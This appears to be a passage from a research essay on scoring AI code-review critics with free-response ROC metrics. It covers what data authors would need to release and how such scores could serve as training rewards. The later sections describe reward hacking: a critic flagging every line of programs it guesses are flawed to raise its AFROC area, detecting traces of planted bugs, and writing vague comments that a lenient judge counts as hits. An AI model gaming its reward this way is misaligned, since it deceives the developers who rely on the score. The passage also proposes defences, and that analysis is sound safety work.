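Precision and recall are enough to report how one critic performs at one setting, if the outputs resemble everyday work and someone has judged the unmatched flags. Adding the number of false flags per output takes no extra work. Precision and recall aren't enough to rank critics with different reporting thresholds, which most benchmarks try to do.

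### What authors would have to release

A published average can't be rescored under a different matching rule or with a different judge. Other researchers need the individual flags:

- every flag, with its location, rating, full text and the run it came from
- every output that each critic reviewed, including those where it raised no flags
- the list of errors, with all the passages where a flag could count as a hit
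- the label for each flag, who or what assigned it, and the matching rule
- the prompts, including any limit on the number of flags

Leaving out the outputs without flags would make a critic that raises few flags look worse, because the clean programs it left unflagged would no longer count in the denominator of false flags per output. These outputs are easy to forget because they add no rows to a table of comments.

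Private code is an obstacle to full release. Yang and colleagues published the open-source part of CRBugBench but couldn't release their full replication package. A company could still publish flag ratings and labels with anonymous program numbers. Outsiders could then recompute the areas and test differences, but they couldn't check the matching.

### Free-response scores as training rewards

A developer could also train a critic to maximize a free-response score. The reward could be the AFROC area, computed on each batch of flawed and clean programs by the same pair counting as in the eight-program dataset.

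Scoring critiques by AFROC area would discourage padding. CriticGPT's length bonus rewarded every quoted passage, right or wrong, and the preference model had to penalize the bad ones. Only hits raise the AFROC area, and a confident false flag on a clean program reduces the credit for every hit with a lower rating.

Early in training, it might also teach the critic to report nothing, since reporting nothing scores 0.5 and a weak critic can score less. The developer could start with easier bugs or with a critic that already scores well above 0.5.

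A more capable critic could exploit the fact that the AFROC ignores false flags on flawed programs. Suppose the critic from the eight-program dataset also flags every line of programs A to D, with a rating below all its others. The three bugs it had missed now count as hits, and each one outranks the two clean programs without flags. The AFROC area rises from 0.625 to 0.719, although the extra flags carry no information about where the bugs are. The AFROC1 does count false flags on flawed programs, but only the highest-rated one on each program, so its area would still rise from 0.586 to 0.633.

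The critic can use this trick only if it can identify which programs are flawed, and planting flaws may leave traces that help it do so. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell altered code from the original. Small models performed poorly, but performance improved steadily with size. The developer could make the traces useless by having the people who plant the flaws also make harmless edits to the clean programs.

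A simpler defence is to charge for every false flag. If a hit is worth $100 and a false flag costs $20, flagging every line of four 60-line programs would gain $300 for the three extra bugs and lose about $4,600 for the false flags. But this reward ignores the ratings, so it gives the critic no reason to rank its flags honestly. The developer could ask for probabilities and add a penalty for inaccurate ones, such as the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a hit, 0 for a false flag).

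If a model applies the matching rule, a critic can also cheat by learning to write vague comments that the model accepts as hits. A lenient judge would let most false flags go unpenalized too. When judging comments from GPT-5-mini with self-revision in *CR-Bench-v2*, GPT-5.4 classed 2.5% as noise and DeepSeek V4 Flash classed 58.3%.

For code, tests can replace much of the judge's work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* proposes running tests on both the original program and the model's suggested fix. Yang and colleagues describe another benchmark, c-CRAB, which checks whether a separate coding model can use a review to write a repair that passes the tests. A training reward could likewise give credit only if acting on the comment fixes the planted bug. The developer would have to limit the size of the repair, because a strong coding model might rewrite the whole program and fix the bug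 regardless of the comment.
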